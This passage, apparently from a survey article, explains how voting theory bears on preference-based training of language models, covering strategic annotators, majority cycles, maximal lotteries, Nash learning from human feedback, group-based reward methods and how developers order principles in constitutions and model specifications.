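The main results also assume that all annotators share the same $b$. If $b$ varied, a naturally hasty person would seem to have strong preferences. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, but Echenique and colleagues argue that recording them would cost almost nothing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a related task, adapting a reward model to a new type of person from a few examples. It proves that binary labels alone are not always enough and that adding response times solves the problem.

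### Annotators who misreport

Richer feedback gives annotators more ways to exaggerate. For example, an annotator who knew that fast answers counted for more could answer fast. Annotators can also manipulate ordinary comparisons, just as voters can manipulate elections. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule selects a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three alternatives can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter will sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences.

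The 23 annotators from earlier are in such a situation. C leads B by one Borda point, and nine annotators rank B first, C second and A last. If one of them falsely reports a preference for A over C, C loses a point and ties with B. If two do so, B wins, and a reward model fitted to all the pairs would also score B highest. This is consistent with the finding by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia that a vote for an answer never harms it, because these annotators report their preference for B honestly and lie only about A and C.

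With only two answers the theorem does not apply, and nobody can gain by misreporting in a majority vote. But if a rule gave more influence to people who reported strong preferences, everyone who preferred Y, even slightly, would report a strong preference, because they would all want the policy to give Y as often as possible. Any rule that removes this incentive must treat all of Y's supporters alike, however strong their preferences. In the opening example, a majority vote selects Y and lowers average utility by 0.2.

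Strategic behavior would also remove the mistakes that indicate strength of preference in the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator who wanted Y to win would choose it every time rather than 73 percent of the time. If all annotators always chose the option they preferred, Y's win rate would rise from 52.6 to 70 percent, and the distortion bounds that assume a moderate $\eta$ would no longer apply.

The same conflict between strength and sincerity appears when annotators give ratings. Suppose five people rate an answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own rating. The mean is 6, but if the first person reports 0 instead of 4, it falls to 5.2, which is closer to the 4 they want. The median is also 6. It stays at 6 if the first person reports any lower number and rises if they report a higher one, so they can't gain by misreporting, and neither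 can anyone else.

The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far away the other ratings are, even when those distances reflect sincere preferences. In the opening example, the utility gaps have a mean of −0.2 and a median of +1. A developer who used the median would choose Y whether the minority lost 3 units or 300.

Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) use medians to train reward models. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, they study labelers who manipulate noisy pairwise labels and propose a method called Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning that labelers can gain little by misreporting. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the output of the usual fitting procedure. Taking a median over labelers requires a separate estimate for each of them, so the developer must know who supplied each label and collect enough labels from each person.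 The median may also discard sincere differences in strength of preference, as in the two-answer example.

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people reported their weights directly. In their setting, utilities are linear and the model repeatedly chooses between two answers. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two answers to query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, and Wojtowicz and colleagues define its impact as

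$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

A person with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta)$ compared with choosing at random. The vector $\psi(\theta)$ therefore contains everything that matters for anyone's welfare, and the problem becomes choosing a point from a convex set of possible impacts. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each person, other people's reports determine a menu of available impacts and the rule selects the one that this person likes best.

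Two kinds of rule satisfy this condition. One takes a separate vote on each query and counts only which answer people prefer. The other is random dictatorship, which selects an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Both also respect unanimity when everyone has the same preferences. A single model can produce the same average effect as random dictatorship by giving each answer as often as annotators prefer it, so if 70 percent prefer Y, the model gives Y 70 percent of the time. In the opening example, this lowers average utility by 0.14, compared with 0.2 under majority vote.

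Ordinary RLHF can amount to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it does when annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the mix of annotators is the same for every query. The reason is the condition that a fitted Bradley-Terry model satisfies. If $p_z$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer to query $z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,p_z\big]$$

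As long as the training queries resemble those that users later ask, the model's impact equals the average of the impacts that individual annotators would have chosen. An annotator who lied would only move this average away from their own preference. This protection against lying holds only if the model chooses each answer with its fitted probability. If a developer instead trains the policy hard towards the highest reward, and many answers are available, the result is again Borda count, which gives annotators incentives to misreport.

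The same framework covers aims that give up strategyproofness, such as maximizing average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. These aims require the developer to know how strong people's preferences are, and so to trust people to report that strength truthfully.

The risk that paid annotators will manipulate labels depends on their incentives, which usually don't favor it. OpenAI selected and kept contractors for its early projects partly because they agreed with the researchers, so a contractor who tried to steer the model risked losing the job. Researchers did observe paid annotators labeling in ways that suggested they were saving effort, such as preferring copied summaries in 2019. Such labels are unreliable, but they are not strategic in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's sense unless the annotators cared what the model would later write.

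Users who rate a chatbot's answers, or members of an organized group invited to a public consultation, have more reason to care. Their misreports would be hard to detect in a standard dataset, because a false preference for A over C looks the same as a sincere one and the records do not show whether the same person supplied both of the suspicious labels.

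## Alternatives to a single pooled reward

Even if annotators were sincere and reported how strongly they felt, a reward model would still place every answer on one scale, and some groups have preferences that no single scale can express. Researchers have developed two kinds of alternative. In one, the developer drops the reward and trains the policy to win comparisons against other policies. In the other, the developer keeps a separate reward for each person or group and combines them later.

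### Majority cycles and how often they occur

Rewards are numbers on one scale, so they cannot agree with every majority in a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove that if there are no cycles and no exact ties, some reward agrees with every majority. Scoring each answer by the number of majority contests it wins gives such a reward. Checking the answers three at a time is enough to rule out cycles, because without ties, any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves.

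The Bradley-Terry model is more demanding because it has to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. The three reward gaps around any triangle of answers cancel out, so the log-odds of the three contests must add up to zero. For the earlier group of 23 annotators, the sum is

$$\ln\tfrac{12}{11} + \ln\tfrac{13}{10} + \ln\tfrac{15}{8} \approx 0.98$$

A cycle always makes this sum differ from zero, but preferences with a consistent majority ranking can do so too.

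To estimate how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues fix a panel of three or more annotators and let the number of answers grow. Each annotator independently ranks all the answers, and in the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. With $n$ answers, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

If three annotators rank a large set of answers at random, their majority preferences will almost certainly contain a cycle. They can rank three answers in 216 equally likely ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or one in 18. If 300 answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3 percent, and millions of other triples might contain one.

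The theorem requires the number of answers to grow. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mistakenly cites it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. With only three answers, cycles are uncommon. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle.

A second theorem replaces the assumption that all rankings are equally likely with the Luce model, in which each answer $y$ has a positive weight $\lambda_y$. An annotator fills first place by drawing an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining answers. Cycles still become almost certain as answers are added, provided all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

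Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models fundamentally cannot capture human preferences, but their model of annotators supports only the narrower claim that majority preferences in a small panel can form cycles. Under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y+\lambda_z)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\ln\lambda_y$, so a single reward fits the population perfectly. Cycles appear because the panel judges many answers of similar quality, and some of its majorities go against the population's by chance. If the weights $\lambda$ differ, asking more people about the same answers would eventually remove the cycles.

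Adding annotators would not remove the cycle if the population were divided into three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Liu and colleagues cite a real cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001, but it is unclear how often people's preferences over a chatbot's answers form one. The tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers mentioned earlier measured the agreement cost, which can be positive without any cycle. Counting cycles requires at least three answers per prompt and several annotators for every pair. The Habermas Machine rankings have this form, but a dataset with two answers per prompt cannot contain a cycle within a prompt.

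### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any answer that the developer selects would lose a vote against some other answer. A lottery can avoid this. Let $M_{yz}$ be the number of voters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the number who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $p$, which gives answer $y$ with probability $p_y$, is maximal if

$$\sum_{y,z} p_y\,q_z\,M_{yz} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every other lottery } q$$

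On average, no other lottery beats a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in 1984. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a linear program can find one efficiently.

With three answers in a cycle, the calculation is short. Among the 23 annotators, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. A rival who always chose C would gain 7 votes each time our lottery gave A and lose 3 each time it gave B. To hold this rival to a draw, the lottery must give A and B in the ratio 3 to 7. A rival who always chose B would gain 3 votes against C and lose 1 against A, so A must be three times as likely as C. The maximal lottery is therefore

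$$p_A = \tfrac{3}{11},\qquad p_B = \tfrac{7}{11},\qquad p_C = \tfrac{1}{11}$$

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C won the Borda count, mostly because it beat A by a large margin, but it gets the lowest probability here. That large margin makes A risky to give often, so B, which beats C, gets the highest probability.

A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1, so in the earlier colour example the lottery chooses blue whether or not green is on the list. The rule also handles both earlier clone examples. A beats both B and its misspelled copy by 60 votes to 40, so A wins outright. Adding a paraphrase of C to the 23 annotators' list does not change the probabilities of A and B, and C and its paraphrase share the remaining 1/11. *Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy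 versions of Arrow's main conditions when the outcome may be a lottery. This is compatible with Arrow's theorem, which requires the outcome to be a ranking.

However, maximal lotteries do not represent people in proportion to their numbers. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always selects that answer. Of the 23 annotators, 39 percent rank B first, but the lottery selects B 64 percent of the time. If one annotator switched from ABC to BAC, B would beat both A and C, and the lottery would always select it.

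An annotator can even raise an answer's probability by ranking it lower. Suppose one of the nine people who rank BCA falsely reports CBA. B's margin over C falls from 3 votes to 1, and the lottery becomes 1/9 for A, 7/9 for B and 1/9 for C. B's probability rises from 64 to 78 percent, while that of A, the voter's last choice, falls from 27 to 11 percent. Bradley-Terry fitting with a separate reward for each answer does not have this fault.

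### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can tabulate majority margins for every possible answer to every prompt, so a developer using this rule has to approximate it through training. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to do this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), although they did not describe their method as a voting rule.

They first replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Developers can start with a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, then train it on human comparisons. The estimates need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula and can contain cycles. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, they also don't depend on how often each answer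 was sampled, whereas a reward model's scores do, as the clone examples showed.

Munos and colleagues then define a game between two policies. Each gives an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model decides who wins. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the average probability that policy $\pi$ wins against policy $\pi'$. The aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

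The game is symmetric, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt with known preferences, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, because subtracting one half from each win probability gives a number proportional to the voting margin.

As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Each player pays for its own divergence:

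$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. For the 23 annotators, with $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the equilibrium policy gives A 22 percent of the time, B 42 percent and C 37 percent. A smaller $\tau$ brings the policy closer to the maximal lottery, while a larger $\tau$ keeps it closer to the starting model. The penalty also smooths the jump when one vote breaks the cycle.

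Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward because the best answer depends on the opponent. If a policy trained on the 23 annotators' preferences against its own latest version starts by giving all three answers equally often, C has the highest win rate, as the Borda count implies. As the policy moves towards C, B wins more often because it beats C. Once the policy favours B, A becomes the best reply, and then C again. Nash learning can thus be seen as a Borda count whose opponents change during training. The average of all the policies may converge while the latest one keeps cycling through the answers, but it would be impractical to store every past version of a large language model to compute that average.

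The algorithm Nash-MD avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy and the starting model:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta_t P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size at update $t$. Each update starts from the blend and raises the probability of answers that often beat it. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, and that after $T$ updates its divergence from it is at most

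$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The proof assumes that every answer has its own adjustable probability and that each update is exact, but neither is true of a language model. The practical version samples one answer from the current policy and another from a blend, then uses the preference model's output as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

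Munos and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. They varied the starting model's share in the blend and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the resulting summaries. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each Nash policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with standard RLHF.

| Starting model's share in the opponent | Preferred to standard RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
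| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (the opponent never changes) | 14.8% |

A small share worked best, though the results did not change smoothly with the share. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to show that the method is practical for language models, not that it is superior. The two approaches used different learned models, and the researchers did not tune the settings carefully. The test also used a single AI judge, so it provides no evidence about how the method treats people who disagree.

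Nash learning and reward maximization can lead to different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In an example from the same paper, three answers have rewards 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Reward maximization chooses a mixture of the first two answers, which has an average reward of 0.73, over always giving the third, which has a reward of 0.69. Nash learning chooses the third answer because people prefer it to the mixture 50.5 percent of the time. Without the restriction, both methods would choose the second answer. Actual language models are also restricted, because training changes many answers' probabilities together.

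Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium suits diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A tiny change in the group sizes can switch a fully optimized reward-based policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time.

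Liu and colleagues develop this argument by proving that, without the penalty and with no exact ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. In their model of a fixed panel, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three annotators, the probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many answers make a winner about half as likely. They conclude that Nash learning is more likely than RLHF to preserve minority preferences.

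The conclusion has the same weakness as their result about cycles, because the mixing predicted by the theorem depends on majorities within a small panel. If annotators follow the Luce model and one answer has the highest weight, that answer is the Condorcet winner in the population. With a preference model that accurately estimated the population's preferences, the policy would always give that answer, as it would if it fully optimized a reward.

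Even a mixed equilibrium can leave out an answer. In one example, four answers form a majority cycle, but the equilibrium gives each of the first three a third of the time and never gives the fourth. The fourth answer beats the first by two to one and loses to the second and third by the same margin.

### A voting rule rediscovered

Researchers developed this method from game theory and machine learning, largely independently of the work on voting. Munos and colleagues base their equilibrium on John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem and their algorithm on mirror descent, a standard optimization technique. They cite earlier research on computer players for poker-like games and Stratego, but no work on social choice.

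Another route began with dueling bandits, learning problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues introduced the term "von Neumann winner" for a lottery that is at least as likely to win as to lose against any option. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study the corresponding goal for learning from human feedback, and Munos and colleagues then added the penalty for divergence.

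Gokul Swamy and colleagues knew more of the voting literature than Munos and colleagues did. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published shortly after the Munos paper, they call the solution a "minimax winner" and credit the idea to social choice theory. Their algorithm samples several attempts at a task from one policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each attempt by its share of wins. It needs neither a reward model nor a second policy. They tested it on simulated control tasks rather than a chatbot.

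*Jackpot!* made the connection with maximal lotteries explicit in January 2025. It proves that Nash learning and several variants approximate a maximal lottery, and so inherit its consistency with majorities and its resistance to clones. It also considers standard RLHF on a perfectly symmetrical cycle of preferences. All the answers should have equal rewards, but random variation in training will leave one slightly ahead, and policy training then magnifies this meaningless lead.

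The rediscovery was useful in practice because the 1960s rule came with no method for applying it to billions of possible answers. Voting theorists had already worked out properties of the rule that the machine-learning papers did not examine. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can satisfy attractive axioms while the policy trained on it does not. Nash learning avoids this problem by applying the rule to the policy itself, although errors in the preference model can still distort the result.

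### Keeping several rewards

A developer can also represent a cycle with several rewards. Each reward ranks the answers without contradiction, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Methods that do this differ in how they divide people up and how they use the resulting rewards.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It sorts annotators with similar preferences into groups, fits a reward $r_g$ to each group $g$, and trains one policy for whichever group is worst off:

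$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The objective does not include group sizes, so a group with 1 percent of the population has as much claim to protection as one with 50 percent. This equal treatment is the purpose of an egalitarian rule, but it is also a reason to be careful about what counts as a group.

The objective also depends on levels of reward, but comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people gain 1 unit from getting answer Y instead of Z, and the other 30 percent lose 3. The table shows the policy that maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards without the penalty.

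| Answer given a reward of zero | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Z, for both groups | Always Z |
| Y, for both groups | Always Y |
| The answer each group likes less | Y 75% of the time |

All three conventions fit the comparisons equally well, so the developer has to choose one.

In 2025 Daniel Halpern and others proposed pairwise calibrated ensembles, which do not require the developer to define groups or record who supplied each label. The developer trains several rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_K$ with weights $w_k$ that add up to one, such that for every pair of answers

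$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_k(y) > r_k(z)\big] = P(y\succ z)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, rewards with 70 percent of the total weight should score that answer higher. The developer can train a separate policy for each reward and choose among the policies in proportion to the rewards' weights. But training requires information about how divided people are on each pair of answers, which is difficult to learn from one label per comparison.

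Calibration does not identify the population uniquely. The 23 annotators' rankings are perfectly calibrated, but so is an ensemble that ranks ABC with weight 8/23, BCA with 5/23, CAB with 4/23 and CBA with 6/23, because it reproduces all three head-to-head results. A developer using this ensemble who followed each reward in proportion to its weight would give C 43 percent of the time, although only 26 percent of the annotators rank C first. The developer would give B 22 percent of the time, although B is the most common first choice at 39 percent.

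In a 2026 ICLR paper, Kihyun Kim and colleagues ask which divisions of the population are compatible with the pairwise data and construct a policy that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Their axioms also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting, and this limit depends on the group's share of the population. An adjustable setting lets the developer give up some proportionality to favour a Condorcet winner.

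Head-to-head results do limit how many annotators can rank each answer first. Only 8 of the 23 annotators prefer A to C, so at most 8 can rank A first. Similarly, at most 11 can rank B first and at most 10 can rank C first. A policy that gives answers in proportion to these limits comes closer to the true shares of first choices than the maximal lottery does. The next table compares the methods on this one group (some rows do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding).

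| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, then policy training with $\beta = 0.1$ | 3% | 35% | 62% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Nash learning with $\tau = 0.1$ | 22% | 42% | 37% |
| Proportional to the limits on first choices | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Actual first choices | 35% | 39% | 26% |

### A jury of reward models

The methods described so far treat preferences as fixed. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) worries that a model trained on today's preferences could hold back moral change if people use it for decades. She proposes a system with a replaceable jury of personal reward models.

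The developer first uses comparisons from many identified annotators to learn a small set of shared reward functions. Person $n$'s reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R_n(y) = w_{n1}V_1(y) + \dots + w_{nK}V_K(y)$$

To add a new person, the developer only has to estimate $K$ weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. When a user asks something, the language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one the user sees. Freedman favours instant runoff because it is independent of clones.

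The jury counts only rankings, so doubling all of a person's weights does not change their ballot, and every juror has the same formal influence.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She used six moral concerns, including care, equality, loyalty and purity, as the shared reward functions. She chose the weights by hand, with a majority and a minority outlook in the 16th and 21st centuries and an even split in the 20th. She then fitted a personal model to each person's comparisons to recover their preferences. On new questions, the models ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly, depending on the century.

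Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules: Borda count, the Copeland rule, instant runoff and plurality, which counts only first choices. For juries from a single century, the most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in 7 of 9 cases. For juries that mixed the centuries, it was the same on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, for example, plurality and instant runoff most often chose one answer, while Borda and Copeland most often chose another.

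Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. Her results only partly support this. The 20th-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of less than 0.1, almost as low as in the mixed juries, yet all four rules gave the same result on every question. Among single-century juries, the rules' results differed only twice, both times for 21st-century juries, whose members were more alike. Whether the rules give different results probably depends on the pattern of disagreement among jurors as well as the amount.

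The selection of jurors also had a large effect. When mixed juries voted on marriage under instant runoff, the most frequent winner won in only 41 percent of the draws. Even if a developer published the voting rule, the answers users received could still depend largely on which jurors were drawn, unless the jury were bigger or chosen to match the population more closely.

To keep the jury current, Freedman would recruit new people at regular intervals and retire the oldest group. She proves that the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most the sum of three errors, which come from estimating each juror's weights, having a limited number of jurors, and including people recruited in the past. If values change by at most $\delta$ per period and the jury covers $\omega$ periods, the last error is at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$. Covering more periods makes the jury larger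 but less current.

With six shared functions, halving the sampling error may take at least 32 times as many jurors. The bound also measures values only in terms of the original functions. If people begin to care about something that none of these functions captures, new jurors cannot express it until the developer learns a new set. Freedman presents the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledges that it is too small to show when the voting rule matters in general.

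### Costs of the alternatives

A reward model needs 64 evaluations to score 64 answers, while a preference model needs 2,016 to compare every pair. Nash learning avoids most of these comparisons by sampling, but each training step still requires both an opponent's answer and the policy's own. Methods with several rewards multiply the work of training and often require labels that record who supplied them. With Freedman's shared functions, adding jurors takes little extra computation, but the model has to write several answers for every one that a user sees.

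Maximal lotteries and proportional policies also answer contested questions at random. If two people asked the question behind the 23 annotators' lottery, they would get different answers 51 percent of the time. Randomness may be fair for choosing among poems or styles of explanation, but it is harder to defend when one person is refused and another is helped with the same request, or when the answers give conflicting medical advice. A developer could draw once and give everyone the same answer, but when the preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer to the one drawn.

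Under any rule that protects groups, the result depends on how the groups are chosen. Suppose a developer divides annotators by country, and women in two countries share a preference that most men in both reject. Each country's reward would mostly reflect the men's view, and a max-min policy over countries would not help the women. Grouping annotators by how similar their choices are could identify these women as a group, but the developer would still have to decide how many groups to allow. With a single group, the method is ordinary RLHF. With one group per person, a single annotator with unusual preferences could determine the policy.

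Personalization gives each user answers suited to that user's own reward, which seems to avoid aggregation. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer and 30 percent the other, everyone can have the one they like. But with full personalization, someone in the majority would never see the other answer, while under a proportional policy they would see it in three replies out of ten. The effect could build up over time, because users would compare only answers already adapted to them, and their labels would provide little evidence of how they might judge other answers. Personalization also can't settle cases in which the answer affects someone other than the user, such as a request for help harassing a neighbour.

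Some disagreements may be better handled by changing the kind of answer than by changing how an answer is chosen. Freedman draws on a classification by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) that includes "Overton pluralism", which aims to cover the range of reasonable views on a question. One answer that fairly described the positions behind A, B and C would need no lottery, and everyone would see the same text. Someone would still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and a user who wanted a recommendation might not get one.

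## What model developers do now

As far as public documents show, social choice theory has changed how researchers describe preference training more than it has changed the training itself. Standard software still fits a Bradley-Terry model. The biggest changes since InstructGPT came instead from programs that check answers automatically, AI judges, and written rules for how a model should behave. All three reduce the need for human comparisons, but someone still has to choose the rules and decide which one takes priority when two conflict.

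### Vocabulary, experiments and software

The vocabulary of social choice theory has spread furthest. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues has six authors, one of whom works at Google Research, and researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash learning. Teaching material has changed less. In 2024 Nathan Lambert was one of twelve authors who urged developers to use social choice theory. Yet no chapter or section heading in the September 2026 version of his textbook mentions voting or social choice, and its chapter on reward models begins with the Bradley-Terry model.

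Some of the theory has also led to new training methods. Halpern and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 and 2025 whose methods train a policy towards an equilibrium, as Nash learning does. The papers include *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* and *Direct Nash Optimization*.

Developers can now try Nash learning without writing the algorithm themselves. Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source library for training language models, has included a trainer for Nash-MD since at least version 0.11.1, according to Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* documentation. Hugging Face's example model is a version of Qwen2 with half a billion parameters, which is very small for a language model.

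In August 2026 the library listed 17 trainers. Hugging Face marked the Nash-MD trainer as experimental, but it gave the same label to the trainer for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, so the label is weak evidence of whether developers use a method. The trainers for direct preference optimization and ordinary reward models did not have the label. None of the 17 names refers to a voting rule or to separate rewards for different groups. The list shows which methods are easy to try but doesn't show which ones developers use in their products.

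There is less evidence about the products. Halpern and colleagues claim that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's label. They cite eight works from 2020 to 2024, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, who collected a single label for most comparisons. The claim is therefore weak evidence about models released in 2025 and 2026. Lambert notes that large technology companies often keep cutting-edge research on these methods hidden.

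### Training with fewer human comparisons

In early 2023, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training, but Lambert now describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In his textbook, he credits Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with introducing verifiable rewards to instruction-following models, and DeepSeek R1 with scaling them up for reasoning.

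A verifiable reward doesn't depend on annotators' preferences, because a program checks the answer. Moving tasks with such rewards out of preference training leaves annotators with fewer comparisons that have a correct answer. Aggregation then affects a smaller part of training, but the remaining disagreements are more likely to come from differences in taste or values than from mistakes.

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a language model that judges answers. This makes labels cheap, but a hundred labels from one model don't represent the preferences of a hundred people. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges name a clear winner even when people are divided, which hides the minority's preference in the same way as a jury's collective ranking. To preserve the disagreement, a developer would have to ask the judge to predict how people would split instead of which answer would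 win.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. If they score an answer by adding up the points for the criteria it meets, each criterion acts as a voter with as many votes as it has points. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for a correct dose and 2 points each for mentioning side effects, using plain language and being brief. An answer with the wrong dose that meets the other three criteria scores 6, while an answer that gets only the dose right scores 5. If the developer instead gave the dose absolute priority, the answer with the correct dose would win.

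Adding points satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an answer's score does not depend on the other answers. It avoids Arrow's theorem by using more than rankings, but the developer must decide how many points brevity should earn compared with a correct dose. Criteria can also overlap. A rubric that rewards both "conciseness" and "no padding" counts nearly the same quality twice. This is like the clone problem, except that the duplicates are criteria, which act as voters, rather than answers.

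### Constitutions and the order of principles

A constitution here is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Halpern and colleagues observe that it moves the aggregation problem up a level. The list itself comes from aggregating principles, and someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

The training method can settle such conflicts without anyone choosing a rule for them. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, an AI judge compared two responses using a principle drawn at random from a list, and the developers trained a preference model on the results. If the judge applies each principle consistently and all are equally likely to be drawn, the principles resemble annotators who each label a random share of the pairs. A flexible Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of these labels ranks the responses by Borda count, with the principles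 as voters. Adding a second version of a principle therefore gives it another vote.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule instead. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should do so, because the default policy against abuse has less authority than the user.

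This is close to what social choice theorists call a serial dictatorship. Suppose each level of authority ranks the possible answers, usually with many ties. The highest level decides first, the next level chooses only among answers that the first leaves tied, and so on. The result is always a ranking that respects unanimity, and the order of two answers never depends on a third. By Arrow's theorem, there must then be a dictator, here the highest level of authority. People with equal claims could reasonably object to making one of them a dictator, but few would object to giving absolute priority to a rule against helping with bombs.

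The order of authority does not settle conflicts within a level, so OpenAI offers what it calls decision rubrics for those, which list considerations "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". For example, an AI agent acting on a user's behalf should avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises, but balance this against finishing the task quickly. The model learns to weigh the considerations itself. Outsiders can't read an aggregation rule from the text, but they could test for some properties, such as whether the model chooses an action that is better on every listed consideration.

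OpenAI's employees have most of the influence over the text. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed wording, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI describes the process as discussion and says its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough. Public feedback has also led to changes.

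Users can override many of the defaults, including those for tone and format, so OpenAI doesn't have to find one style that suits everyone. But anyone who keeps the defaults gets the style OpenAI chose. Users also can't override the highest-level rules, so people who disagree about those rules have to influence OpenAI to change them.

### Asking the public

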